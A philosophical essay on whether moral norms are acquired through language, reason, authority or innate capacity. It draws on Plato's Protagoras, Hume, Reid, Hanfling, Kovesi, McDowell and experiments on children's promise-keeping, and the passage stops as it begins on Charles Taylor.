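# Whether moral values are learned through language or worked out by reason

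## What it means to say that values come from language

People grow up believing that some acts are wrong and others obligatory, and few can say when they began to think so. Philosophers, and more recently psychologists, have offered rival accounts of where these beliefs come from. Plato's *Protagoras* presents an early version of the dispute as a conversation between Socrates and Protagoras, a travelling teacher who charged fees to teach young men to be good citizens.

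Socrates argues that virtue cannot be taught. When the Athenian assembly plans a building, it sends for builders and shouts down anybody else who offers advice. When it debates how to govern the city, it listens even to a smith or a shoemaker, and nobody asks who trained him. Pericles, the leading statesman of the day, had his sons well taught in every subject that had teachers, but he left them to pick up the virtue he had himself by chance.

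Protagoras replies that Socrates sees no teachers of virtue because everyone teaches it: "you might as well ask who is a teacher of Greek". To explain why good men have bad sons, he imagines a city that could survive only if all its citizens played the flute, so everyone coached and scolded everyone else. The best players would not always have the best sons, because natural aptitude would decide who played best, but any citizen would play well compared with someone who had never learned. In the same way, the most unjust man in Athens would seem an expert in justice compared with people who had grown up without schools, courts or laws.

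By itself, the comparison with Greek shows only that a city can teach something without specialists. Children also learn how close to stand to a stranger without a specialist to teach them, and mostly without anyone talking about it. They could learn virtue from the people around them, as they learn Greek, without learning it through language. Elsewhere in the speech, Protagoras comes closer to saying that they do learn it through language. He says that as soon as a child understands speech, the nurse, mother, tutor and father tell him of each thing he does or says "that this is just, and that unjust". Together, these two ideas make up the *immersion view*, which holds that people acquire moral norms mainly by growing up among speakers of a language and taking part in their talk and practices.

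A *norm* here is a rule about conduct that members of a group hold one another to. A *value* is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting and uses to judge conduct. A person's values can conflict with a group's norms, as when someone prizes frankness in a family whose norm is polite silence. In *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, the psychologist Leon Li (2022) separates moral norms, which concern things like fairness, harm and rights, from conventional norms, which concern a group's customs or identity. One conventional norm from Li's experiments with small children is "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of plate." Nobody doubts that children learn conventional norms from other people, so the dispute is about moral norms, such as the rule against hurting someone or the rule that people should keep their word.

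### Four accounts of why a child keeps a promise

Take a child of three or four who has begun to hold that people should keep their promises. On the immersion view she got the norm along with the word. She has heard "you promised" as a complaint, she has watched adults accept some excuses and refuse others, and by the time she can use the word herself she knows what it lets her in for. (Some philosophers say the same of words such as "cruel", which describe an act and condemn it at once.)

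The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, made an argument that supports the immersion view. He claimed that two people who had never lived in society could not make a promise, even if they could read each other's minds. He looked for a mental act that the words "I promise" might report. He ruled out resolving to do the thing, since a resolution alone binds nobody; wanting to do it, since people bind themselves to things they dislike; and willing the deed, since the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns a future one. That leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume thought absurd because obligations depend on feelings, and nobody can create a feeling by deciding to have it. A promise must therefore be a human invention, "a certain form of words" by which people accept that others will never trust them again if they fail. If he is right,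 a child cannot have the norm of keeping promises before she has encountered the practice of promising. Hume's account fits the immersion view only partly, though, because he thought that people first keep promises out of self-interest, and that moral feeling joins in later, with help from education and "the artifices of politicians".

A rationalist, who thinks that any thinker can work out moral norms by reasoning, will want the child to reach the norm of keeping promises that way. Hume's example shows how the reasoning might start. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow; if neither of us can rely on the other's word, each works alone and both lose part of the harvest. That reason appeals to self-interest, and rationalists usually want one that would hold even for somebody who could cheat safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several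 candidates. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for instance, grounds the power to promise in its value to people, who can cooperate and depend on one another in new ways once they can bind themselves. Whether small children reason like this, even dimly, is a separate question.

If values come from authority, a child keeps her word because someone stronger makes her. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear a power that can punish them. Hobbes had the state in mind, but for a child that power is the parent. Protagoras also leaves room for authority, saying that adults straighten a disobedient child with threats and blows, like a warped piece of wood.

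The remaining answer is that the norm, or most of it, is inborn. Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, gave this answer in a 1788 work. Reid's *Morals* (2011), a modernised edition of it, says that children are made to rely on promises as soon as they can understand them, and that they are sincere in their own until bad company spoils them. As evidence, Reid wrote that people who could not speak could still give their word by signs, and that they understood what a lie was as early in life as anyone else. He also argued against the view that people invented promising and similar exchanges and then taught them. Teaching is itself an exchange between minds, so a child must be capable of such exchanges before anyone can teach her anything. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it supports only an inborn capacity to take part in exchanges, which is much less than an inborn norm about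 keeping promises.

Reid agreed with Hume that a promise needs outward expression. In *Thomas Reid on Promises and Social Operations of the Human Mind*, Boeker (2021) interprets Reid as holding that a promise does not exist until the other person has accepted it and made the acceptance known. But the signs need not be words. A gesture or a facial expression may be enough, and in some settings so may silence.

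Experiments with children narrow the choice a little. In *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* (Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, 2017), 80 German three- and five-year-olds helped a puppet pull stickers out of a box. The puppet promised half of the children a share, made no promise to the others, and then announced that it would keep all the stickers. Both groups objected about equally often. Three-year-olds protested in 40% of trials after a promise and in 42% without one; for five-year-olds the figures were 47% and 33%, a difference that chance could explain. (Li's summary says three-year-olds protested more after a broken promise, but the counts don't support this.) However, only children who had received a promise appealed to it when they complained, the younger ones in 17% of trials and the older ones in 27%. In two further studies, children who had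 promised to continue a cleaning job worked longer than children who had made no promise and children whom an adult had only reminded.

Reid could welcome these results because the children are so young, though a defender of the immersion view will point out that they had already been exposed to German for three years. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that children reason their way to the norm, especially given earlier work that Kanngiesser and colleagues review. In that work, children do not explain that speakers are responsible for doing what they promised until about seven, and do not tell a promise from a prediction such as "I promise it will rain" until their teens. The last finding is also a problem for the immersion view, at least in the simple form in which a child learns the norm by mastering the word, because three-year-olds act on promises long before they fully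 understand the word.

### Four questions inside one

These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because "where does the norm come from?" can mean how a person acquires the norm, what it requires, why it motivates people, or what justifies it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises shows that one philosopher can give very different answers about what a promise is and why it binds. For Hobbes, a single person can make a promise by an act of will, handing over a right to somebody else, without any existing convention. But the promise binds because of a social arrangement, the power that punishes defaulters. For Hume, the promise itself is a product of convention, like a move in a game, but its binding force does not come from a duty to the convention.

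Even people who hold a norm firmly can find it hard to state what it requires. Hume noticed that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money must pay, while a man who promises a robber money need not, although both promise out of fear. A child who has learned "keep your promises" still has to learn this exception. Nor would a complete record of the sentences from which she learned the rule explain why she keeps it when nobody is looking. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello (2019) observes that most basic human motives work like carrots, whereas obligation "is a stick". People feel pressure to meet their obligations, and they owe an excuse or an apology when they don't.

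A person can consistently hold that children learn to keep promises from the talk around them, that they do so at first for fear of a scolding, and that promise-keeping has a good justification which most of them never hear. The immersion view of how children acquire values is compatible with the rationalist view of how those values are justified, so evidence for either view does not refute the other.

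### Whether its origin can discredit a belief

Many people feel that something is wrong with a moral belief if they hold it only because of where they grew up. The standard reply is that this commits the *genetic fallacy*, which an open textbook from the University of Groningen defines as confusing an account of where something came from with its justification. According to Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), the distinction between how someone arrives at a belief and what supports it has been widely known at least since a 1938 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Amia Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* sets out the reasoning: everyone believes everything because of accidents such as birthplace and schooling, so an accidental origin cannot by itself make a belief false or unjustified. For example, the multiplication table is no less reliable because pupils learn it from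 whoever happens to teach them.

The reply works best when other evidence is available. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the Blog of the APA, uses the example of smoking bans, which the Nazis also introduced. That history is irrelevant because medical evidence would have shown that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never existed. Without such evidence, a belief's origin matters, as it does with testimony. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that a liar's argument may be sound even though his word is worth little. A child who thinks promises are binding because her mother said so is relying on testimony, so it matters whether her mother is a good judge. Her mother's reliability no longer matters once the child can give an argument of her own.

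The way people came to hold a belief can even be evidence for it. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes inferences from the best explanation of why people hold a belief to the conclusion that it is probably true. Someone might make such an inference from Reid's claim that every known society, pirates included, has expected its members to keep their word. But a different explanation of the belief could undermine the argument. Perhaps groups that did not teach promise-keeping fell apart, in which case the belief that people should keep promises would have spread whether or not it was true.

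Philosophers who have studied upbringing tend to take a middle position. White (2016), in *The Epistemology of Enculturation*, argues that a belief is not discredited just because a culture influenced it, or because the believer notices that influence. Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences*, concludes that evidence of such influence sometimes undermines a belief, but not always. For moral beliefs, it is hard to say what would play the role of the medical evidence. A person who checks one moral conviction usually checks it against others, which may have come from the same parents in the same years. Rationalists think that reason offers a check independent of these convictions. If they are wrong about that, the origin of moral beliefs matters much more than the origin of smoking bans.

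### How much language is supposed to do

People who say that values come from language may be making a weak, a moderate or a strong claim. The weak claim is that talk is one of several ways children learn norms, which hardly anyone denies. The moderate claim, which is the immersion view proper, is that talk is the main way, and that without it children would still learn some norms, but fewer or cruder ones. The strong claim is that a being without language would have no moral norms at all.

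In a chapter on morality, Li and Tomasello separate the parts that language merely helps from those that require it. Two people can commit to a simple joint task without speaking. In a 2018 experiment that the chapter describes, children aged five to seven could pursue a small reward alone or a large one that required both them and an adult partner. When the partner first gave them a meaningful look with raised eyebrows, the children chose the large reward more often and protested more if the partner then let them down. Li and Tomasello classify legal codes, gossip and giving reasons as requiring language.

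This division is useful, but it does not settle how children acquire norms. The eyebrow experiment shows that people can make a commitment without words, but the children in it were old enough to have been talking for years, so it leaves open whether anyone could acquire the idea of commitment without words. The entries on the other side of the list mostly concern what a group needs in order to set up or revise a norm. Legislators need language to write a traffic code, for example, but a child might learn to wait at the kerb by holding someone's hand. In some cases, language is necessary only by definition. Li and Tomasello say that promise-breaking requires language *if* promising means using words to make an explicit agreement. Reid, who counted signs as well, would have rejected that definition. The strong claim is interesting only for norms that are not defined in terms of words, such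 as the norm against hitting, and a single clear case of a child who holds such a norm without any language would refute it. The middling claim is harder to test, because that requires measuring how much each channel contributes.

That measurement is difficult because language is hard to separate from culture, meaning everything a group passes on by learning. Protagoras's own list of what forms a young Athenian includes much besides talk. After his parents' instruction and the blows, the boy learns poems by heart, then rhythms and scales to make him gentle. He trains his body so that weakness will not make him a coward, and finally he must obey the laws or be punished. Much of this involves words, but they account for only part of it. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, for one, gave the main role in moral education to discipline and membership of a group.

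Children ordinarily learn language and culture together. A child learns Greek from the same people who smile at her, punish her and let her watch how they treat their neighbours, and a punishment teaches something different when it comes with the words "that was unfair". Researchers who want to separate the effects of language and culture have to look for unusual cases: peoples who share a language but not customs, bilinguals who answer the same moral question in each of their languages, or deaf children who grow up in a family but without a sign language. None of these cases separates the two completely. Bilinguals often learned their two languages from different people in different places, and deaf children without a sign language usually invent gestures of their own.

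## The view that a child learns right from wrong by learning what words mean

In *Learning About Right and Wrong* (2003), the British philosopher Oswald Hanfling argued that nobody teaches children the difference between right and wrong, because a child necessarily picks it up in learning its native language. This would explain why many people found it odd when the British Education Secretary called on schools in 1994 to "teach children the ...". Mary Midgley, another British philosopher, observed in *Can Education Be Moral* (1996) that the request did not seem like asking schools to teach the difference between wasp stings and bee stings. Hanfling's claim is stronger than Protagoras's claim that everyone teaches virtue, since Hanfling thought that parents could not bring up a child to speak without passing on the difference between right and wrong.

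The argument starts from single words, such as "steal". Suppose a girl's brother takes her biscuit and someone says that he stole it. Later her aunt takes a biscuit from a plate the girl is holding out to her, and nobody calls that stealing. To use the word as other people do, the girl has to see that her brother had no right to take the biscuit. In learning what "steal" means, she learns that such actions are wrong.

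A child who learns the word "steal" also acquires the feelings that go with it. Hanfling thought this happened "through a kind of conditioning". Adults may say the word in a disapproving voice, get cross when she steals, and sympathize when someone steals from her. In time, she may come to feel indignant about theft and ashamed of her own stealing.

Hanfling then turned from words for particular acts to the concept of a reason, which he thought had moral content. A child who asks why she can't pull the cat's tail may hear that the cat will scratch her or that it hurts the cat, and both answer her question. So a child who is learning what counts as a good reason learns altruistic reasons along with selfish ones, and nobody has to argue her out of pure selfishness. This seems right, but children also hear "because I say so" and "because we don't play with those people", and in some homes these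 end the conversation. Learning to give and take reasons may teach a child that other people's interests count without teaching her how much they count or which people are included.

Hanfling concluded that parents have no choice in the matter. A couple who wanted their daughter to have no view about theft could not achieve this just by skipping moral lessons. They would have to keep the word from her or teach it as a neutral term like "carry", and other speakers would correct her outside the home. Fagin, who trains boys to pick pockets in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, avoids this problem for a while by presenting pickpocketing to Oliver as a game. Parents have more choice with rarer words, since a child can easily grow up without hearing anyone accused of blasphemy, for example.

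### Training before explanation

The idea that conditioning plays a part in learning a language has a background in the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He pointed out that a first language cannot begin with explanations, because the child has no words in which to understand them. According to Moyal-Sharrock's *Coming to Language*, he held that teaching has to start from things the child already does, such as crying when hurt, and that it works by "example, reward, punishment, and suchlike". When a child falls and cries, adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and later sentences, such as "it hurts", which on this view replace the crying rather than describe it.

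A child could first learn the word "steal" as a replacement for a cry of protest. A toddler howls when another child takes his toy, and an adult teaches him to say "that's mine" and, a year or two later, "he stole it" instead. If children learn the word this way, they don't start with a neutral description of the act and then decide whether it is wrong.

Drill alone would only teach a child to make the right sounds at the right moments. Moyal-Sharrock stresses that the child must also come to care about getting it right. In Wittgenstein's example, children learning arithmetic practise sums and are also trained to take a certain attitude to mistakes. That attitude lets a child correct herself and go on to cases nobody has shown her. Learning also depends on trust. "The child learns by believing the adult," Wittgenstein wrote, and he thought that a child who doubted everything from the start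 could not learn to talk.

Three-year-olds act on promises long before they can explain what a promise is, which is a difficulty for this view. Wittgenstein treated understanding a word as an ability to use it, so a follower of his can reply that keeping promises, and complaining when others break theirs, is already a large part of understanding the word. The reply is fair, but it makes the view harder to test, because any sign that a child thinks promises should be kept also counts as a sign that she has begun to learn the word.

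This account partly supports the view that some of morality is inborn. Wittgenstein remarked that nobody could teach the word "pain" to a child who looked happy when hurt and shrieked for no reason, and that the encouragement people use to train a dog to retrieve does not work on a cat. He counted sympathy with someone who cries out among the natural reactions on which language builds. A child can therefore learn moral words only if she already minds losing a toy and is moved, at least a little, when somebody else is hurt.

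### Words made for a purpose

Wittgenstein's remarks describe how a child comes to use a word. The philosopher Julius Kovesi (2004), in *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, asked why people have words like "murder" and "steal". He began with the example of tables, which can be round or square, wooden or iron, with three legs or four. No list of such features settles what a table is. People call all these objects tables because they need flat surfaces at a convenient height when they sit. Kovesi called the variable features the *matter* of a concept, and the reason for grouping the objects together its *form*.

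Kovesi thought that murder had the same structure. Stabbing a man, poisoning him and pushing him off a cliff look different, and someone may always think of a new method. They are all murder because in each case someone intentionally kills an innocent person for gain or satisfaction, and people need a word for such acts because they want to blame and discourage them. Someone who did not know this could not recognise a murder committed by a new method. Speakers therefore do not first identify murders and then decide to disapprove of them, he argued: "Evaluation is not an icing on a cake of hard facts." Anyone who understands the word "murder" learns nothing new from the sentence "murder is wrong", though it may remind them why they have the word. Marek Tomeček compared "murder" with neighbouring words and also found that it contains a negative judgment they lack. He likened its use to a court's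 verdict.

Kovesi's best illustration is an invented word. A bus conductor prints a fivepenny ticket for a passenger who wanted a fourpenny one. He has to account for every ticket, so he keeps it and sells it to the next passenger who asks for a fivepenny one. An inspector gets on, finds that the ticket has expired, and demands an explanation. Other conductors have had the same trouble, and after years of swapping such stories in the canteen they begin to call this kind of ticket a "misticket". While only conductors use the word, it names a nuisance. Once the inspectors have joined the conversation and accepted the word, a conductor can say "there's a misticket in the back" and he and the passenger are excused. The rules for using the word are now also rules for how to behave on the buses. Later recruits don't need to repeat the arguments, because they "grow into a form of life by learning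 the language of their colleagues".

A child who learns the word "steal" is in the same position as the recruit. She learns that stealing is wrong as she learns the word, and she may never hear the arguments that led to that judgment. But in Kovesi's story, everyone affected by the new word has a say in what it will mean, which is often not the case in real life.

### Whether the judgment can be taken off the word

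Philosophers call concepts like these *thick concepts*, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. A thick concept, such as cruelty or courage, both describes and evaluates. "Good" and "wrong" express *thin* concepts, which evaluate but describe little or nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought thick concepts are guided by the world, because the facts determine where they apply, and guide action, because they often give people a reason to act or refrain.

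The word "steal" has both a descriptive and a moral side. It applies only when someone has knowingly taken a thing that belonged to somebody else, without the owner's agreement. A man who goes home with the wrong umbrella by mistake has not stolen it. To say that he stole it is normally also to say that he did something bad, and to give other people a reason not to copy him. The two sides are hard to separate because the description includes ownership, and to say that the umbrella belongs to somebody is already to say who may take it and who may not.

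Some philosophers nevertheless think that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a moral word's meaning can be separated. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives the formula that Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare used, in which calling an act by a thick term means saying that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and approving or disapproving of it because of them. Hare compared such terms to national slurs. A person who does not despise Germans can say "German" instead of the slur and convey the same information. Few moral words in English have a neutral equivalent of this kind, but Hare thought that speakers could make one whenever they liked by using a special tone of voice or scare quotes. If he was right, a child could learn which acts people call stealing without approving or disapproving of any of them.

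John McDowell's reply uses the example of an outsider who cannot enter into the sexual morality behind the word "chaste", even in imagination. If "chaste" meant a neutral description plus an attitude, the outsider should be able to learn the description from a long list of people and acts that insiders have called chaste, and then apply it to a new case. McDowell thought he could not, because the items on the list have nothing in common except what the insiders see in them. Hare answered that the outsider could look for similarities between the old cases and the new one, and McDowell's side replies that the relevant similarities are themselves evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* identifies this as the basic disagreement. People struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without using the word "cruel" or something close to it, which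 counts somewhat in McDowell's favour.

Even so, McDowell's argument does not show that description and evaluation are fused. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, suggest that calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain unspecified features that make any distribution good. This definition separates description from evaluation, but the outsider still could not apply the word without judging for himself which features make a distribution good.

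This dispute matters less for children than the amount written about it suggests. Williams agreed with McDowell, but he required only that an anthropologist "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste". She can do that for a year and go home with her own sexual morality unchanged. So McDowell's argument could show at most that a child who correctly uses "steal" understands why people object to stealing, not that she objects to it herself.

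Hanfling can answer that the anthropologist, unlike a child, already has a first language with its own moral words, and can use it to keep her distance from the new ones. A child learning "steal" has no other moral vocabulary to fall back on. She believes the adults, and learns to put their words in scare quotes only years later, if ever. This is plausible, but it is a claim about child psychology, and analysing what "steal" means cannot establish it.

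### The thief who understands and does not care

An *amoralist* is someone who uses moral words correctly but is unmoved by them. Dickens's Artful Dodger comes close. He asks Oliver whether he knows what a "prig" is, which was slang for a thief. Oliver starts to say "thief" but stops out of politeness. The Dodger says that he is one, and that he would "scorn to be anything else". He understands the language, and the thieves' word "prig" is something like Hare's neutral twin, a word for the same people without the disapproval.

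A defender of Hanfling could say that the amoralist uses the word "steal" only at second hand, for what other people call stealing. Kovesi gives this some support, since he thought that people can break the rules for a word either by applying it to the wrong things or by ignoring its point, as when an inspector agrees that a ticket is a misticket and scolds the conductor anyway. Similarly, a man who said "yes, I stole your watch, so what are you complaining about?" would show that he had missed something about stealing. But an amoralist can agree that the owner has every right to complain, keep the watch anyway, and complain loudly when somebody robs him, so it is hard to see what part of the word's meaning he lacks.

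Hanfling would do better to admit that the amoralist understands the word "steal" and to say that his feelings are at fault. Hanfling treated the feelings as a product of conditioning, and conditioning can fail. But this answer weakens his view, because if someone can grasp the whole meaning of "steal" and feel nothing, learning the meaning gives a person knowledge of a norm, and whether respect for other people's property becomes one of his values depends on something else, such as how people treated him while he was learning. Amoralists must also be a minority if Kovesi is right about why the word exists, because a community in which nobody minded theft would have had no use for the word, and its children would not learn it.

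### Bread for the starving

If a starving man takes a loaf from a shop, a reformer might say that this isn't stealing, or that it is stealing but isn't wrong. English speakers understand both remarks, and the second is a problem for the view that "steal" already means something wrong. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used a similar case to study moral reasoning. In the story, which Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values* quotes, a druggist sells the only medicine that can save Heinz's wife for ten times what it cost him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks into the shop "to steal the drug". Kohlberg then asks whether Heinz should have done it, which would be a pointless question if the meaning of "steal" settled the matter.

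Hanfling could say that stealing is wrong unless something outweighs it. People ask Heinz to justify stealing the drug, which they would not do if he had bought it, so calling an act stealing still counts against it. But a child who has learned the word "steal" would then have learned only that stealing needs a justification, which is much less than learning the difference between right and wrong.

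Kovesi argued that a new word could remove an exception from a moral rule, and he used lying as an example. Suppose someone tells a maniac that his intended victim has just run round the corner, when the victim is hiding in the house. Kovesi imagined that English had a word, "savingdeceit", for saving a life by deception. The word would also cover dressing the victim as an old woman or pushing a wardrobe in front of his hiding place. People would then no longer call what was said to the maniac a lie, and they would be readier to say that lying is always wrong. In the same way, because English already has the word "threat", nobody thinks that a man who "promises" to hit you on the head is bound to keep his word. A word for taking food to stay alive could likewise remove an exception from "stealing is wrong".

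But somebody has to see that the starving man is different before anyone has a reason to coin the word, and having learned "steal" does not help her see it. She may get there with other words she learned in the same way, such as "greedy" or "heartless", so a defender of Hanfling can say that reformers also work with the language they grew up in. Kovesi himself thought that thin words, such as "wrong", play a part in this. He wrote that if English had no word for murder, people would have to say that one killing, unlike another, was wrong, and that by doing so they would begin to form the concept. On this account, a new moral word records a distinction that people have already drawn, and children learn the distinction by learning the word.

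### Words that a speaker may reject

Hanfling's argument applies equally well to "heretic" and "unchaste". A girl in a devout medieval village hears "heretic" used only to condemn. Her elders train her to feel horror at heretics and give her reasons for it that everyone around her accepts as good. If learning "steal" teaches a child that stealing is wrong, learning "heretic" should teach this girl that heresy is wrong. Most people today would say that she came to believe this but didn't learn it, because nobody can learn that something is so when it isn't. Hanfling's argument explains how a child becomes committed to the judgments of the people who teach her to talk, and it explains this just as well when they are mistaken.

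Philippa Foot, an ally of Kovesi's at Oxford, argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and "rude" is a term of condemnation. Critics answer with words like "lewd". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same reasoning would require anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display to call it lewd, and so bad in a way, yet many people accept the description and see nothing bad in the dance. Foot had pointed out that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. This may show that the dance is lewd whatever its defenders call it, but they can still refuse to condemn it. People who reject the judgment in such a word usually avoid it or use it without endorsing it, and they can still know how to apply it, as a historian can say accurately whom the inquisitors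 would have counted as a heretic.

A defender of Hanfling might reply that people can do without the word "heretic", which is useful only where a church cares about policing belief, whereas any group whose members own things needs a word like "steal". Kovesi held that people form moral notions from a point of view that anybody could take, and by that standard "heretic" looks like a word coined by those who police belief without consulting the people they police. But a child cannot sort the words this way while she is learning them, since she hears both in the same tone of voice and from the same people. An adult could not apply the standard with confidence either, because Kovesi refused to explain what the moral point of view is, as *Kovesi's Moral Point of View* notes. Even "steal" might not pass, because people who own nothing have seldom had much say in deciding what belongs to whom.

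## The view that language makes a person able to have values at all

The girl in the devout village who learns to condemn heretics may be learning something false, but unlike a cat that hisses at strangers, she is also learning to condemn people for a reason and to say what it is. Some philosophers think a child can do these things only because she has learned to talk. Their claim is more basic than Hanfling's claim that a child who learns the word "steal" learns that stealing is wrong. If they are right, a human being without language would have wants and dislikes but no values, because she could not hold anything to be better than what she happened to want.

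The philosophers John McDowell, a South African who taught at Oxford and then at Pittsburgh, and Charles Taylor, a Canadian, have done the most to develop this view. They argue for it in different ways.

### Acting for a reason

McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) is mainly about how seeing something can justify a belief about it, and he uses ethics as a model. Its central term, the *space of reasons*, comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who described it as the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

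Suppose a man lies to a friend, then blushes and apologises when the friend finds out. A physiologist can explain the blush by general laws about blood vessels. To understand the apology, we have to see what the man took to be his reason for it, namely that he had misled a friend. We can also ask whether that was a good reason, a question that doesn't apply to the blush. Someone in the space of reasons can believe and do things for reasons, and other people can ask her to defend those beliefs and actions.

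In a 1999 lecture, published in *Reason and Nature* (edited by Willaschek, 2000), McDowell argued that anyone who acquires a language acquires a *second nature*, a set of abilities that upbringing makes as natural to her as the ones she was born with. One of these is the ability to respond to reasons, such as apologising because she has a reason to. This ability can seem to fall outside nature because scientific laws, such as those of physiology, do not explain it. McDowell rejected the assumption that only what such laws explain is natural.

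McDowell took the idea from Aristotle's account of how people become good. Adults make a small boy share his food with his sister, and at first he does it because he has to. If his upbringing goes well, he comes to see for himself that her having nothing is a reason to give her some. McDowell thinks the boy has discovered this reason, not invented it. Crispin Wright's *Human Nature?* quotes at length a passage in which McDowell says that the demands of ethics are "there in any case, whether or not we are responsive to them", and that a decent upbringing opens people's eyes to them. McDowell calls this process *Bildung*, German for formation by upbringing, and thinks people learn to respond to reasons of every kind through it.

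Language plays the largest part in *Bildung*. In a review of the book, Pietroski (1996) quotes McDowell's description of a natural language as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". The people who teach a child to talk already treat smoke as a reason to expect a fire, and someone else's arriving first as a reason to wait. She learns these reasons along with the words, so she does not have to work them out alone.

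The reasons a person inherits through language can be bad as well as good. McDowell granted that a vice is as much second nature as a virtue, so an outlook can come naturally to someone without being correct.

### How training could produce someone who reasons

McDowell wrote that human beings "are born mere animals" and turn into thinkers, chiefly by learning to speak. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, asks how that could happen. Wittgenstein thought that teaching has to start with training, but training seems to produce only habits. A dog that has learned to sit on command never goes on to wonder whether it ought to. If the child does see the point of what adults are showing her, on the other hand, she seems to have been a thinker already. (Wittgenstein once worked as a schoolmaster, and after he hit a boy so hard that the boy collapsed, a parent told him that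 he was no teacher but an animal-trainer.)

Meredith Williams, a philosopher whose work Bakhurst discusses, answers that adults extend a courtesy to beginners by treating their sounds as requests and judgments. When a toddler says "juice", her father takes it as a request, though she could not yet make one on her own. Being treated this way gives her a place in the conversation that she gradually learns to fill. The account describes parents' behavior well. But people treat their cats in much the same way, and cats never learn to converse, so the child must bring something of her own.

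Bakhurst thinks the child contributes a good deal, and he uses psychology to explain how. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a baby who reaches for an object too far away. The mother sees this and fetches it. After this has happened often enough, the baby holds out a hand to her instead, and the failed grasp has become pointing, a gesture whose meaning the baby has helped to create. Bakhurst also draws on Tomasello's finding that children can share a goal with a partner from around their first birthday but are not comfortable with the norms of a whole group until about three. Between those ages, their interactions with partners are closer to negotiation than to training.

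The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl believes considerations like these refute the idea that an animal turns into a thinker. Bakhurst agrees with him that training is the wrong model for infancy, but he keeps the idea and revises the account of how the change happens. Doyle (2017) also defends the idea, arguing that a child and an adult can have a real meeting of minds before the child is capable of sophisticated reasoning.

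This is a better answer than Williams's, but it weakens the view somewhat. Sharing a goal with a partner requires no conventional signs, so if it is what makes a child teachable, a large part of the change happens before she has any language. Bakhurst replies that McDowell sets a very high standard for thought, which requires concepts, complete propositions and an awareness of oneself as thinking. McDowell can therefore accept that babies and apes solve problems by imagining what would happen if they acted. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes it less surprising that thought requires language, because thought of this kind is very nearly what people do when they talk.

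### Whether language does the work

Pietroski doubts that learning a language is what makes children rational. He compares becoming rational to puberty, which requires enough food but is mostly determined by genes. The ability to reason might also mature at its own time in any child who has normal company. He thinks that only research can settle how much of this ability is inborn, and that talk of initiation and tradition does not address the question.

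McDowell made the same comparison himself. When students in Münster asked him for a detailed account of how *Bildung* connects with the rest of nature, he replied, in Willaschek's volume, that coming to respond to reasons is part of normal human maturation, like the bodily changes of adolescence. He needed only to show that nothing "spooky" goes on, and this reply may be enough for that. But it concedes most of Pietroski's point, because an ability that develops the way the body does in adolescence is not a product of language.

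A better reply is that puberty brings much the same changes everywhere, whereas people from different places disagree about what counts as a reason for what. An insult to a man's family is a reason to fight in some places and a reason to walk away in others. So even if the ability to use reasons develops on its own, the particular reasons have to come from other people. This seems right as far as it goes, but it supports the more modest view that people get most of their norms from those around them, and doesn't support the idea that nobody could have values without language.

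Pietroski also complains that McDowell's use of "language" makes his claim empty. Linguists use the word for a system of sounds, grammar and meanings, and their discoveries about that system have done little to explain how an animal becomes rational. McDowell uses it for something that includes knowing what counts as a reason, so his claim that children become rational by acquiring a language means only that they become rational by acquiring whatever makes them rational. A defender can reply, following Wittgenstein, that understanding "promise" includes treating a promise as a reason to act, but this reply is much weaker for "table" or the past tense.

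Wright raises a different objection, that McDowell's appeal to second nature does not rule out what McDowell calls *rampant platonism*, the view that moral demands exist in a realm of their own that people detect with some special faculty. McDowell wants to avoid that view while still holding that moral demands do not depend on what anyone happens to think. He thinks second nature lets him do both, since an ordinary upbringing is enough to bring the demands into view. Wright replies that a rampant platonist could agree, and say that an ordinary upbringing is what activates the special faculty. McDowell also says that moral demands are not alien to the contingencies of human life. This could mean only that different practices would be good for creatures with different needs, which everybody accepts. If he means that the basic principles of morality would themselves have been different, he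 needs an argument, and Wright cannot see how he could extend it to logic, which second nature is also meant to cover.

McDowell answered part of this in Münster. Rampant platonists think that the demands of reason come first and that humans are lucky to be able to discover them, while their opponents think that human habits come first and that the demands merely reflect those habits. McDowell holds that nobody can understand either without the other. He declines to explain second nature. He meant the phrase as a reminder of something everyone knows, that children grow up to have reasons, and he told another critic that he felt misunderstood when people asked him for a theory of it. A philosopher is entitled to stop there, but the reminder doesn't explain how children come to have reasons, so McDowell's authority adds little to the case that language is responsible.

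### Words that label and words that create

In *The Language Animal* (2016), Taylor divides theories of language into two families. He traces one to Hobbes, John Locke and the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac. Prospect's *How words shape our world* explains that, on their view, words label things in the world and ideas in people's heads that are already there. Taylor sides with the German writers Johann Georg Hamann, Johann Gottfried Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that some feelings, purposes and relationships could not exist without language. He calls this a *constitutive* theory.

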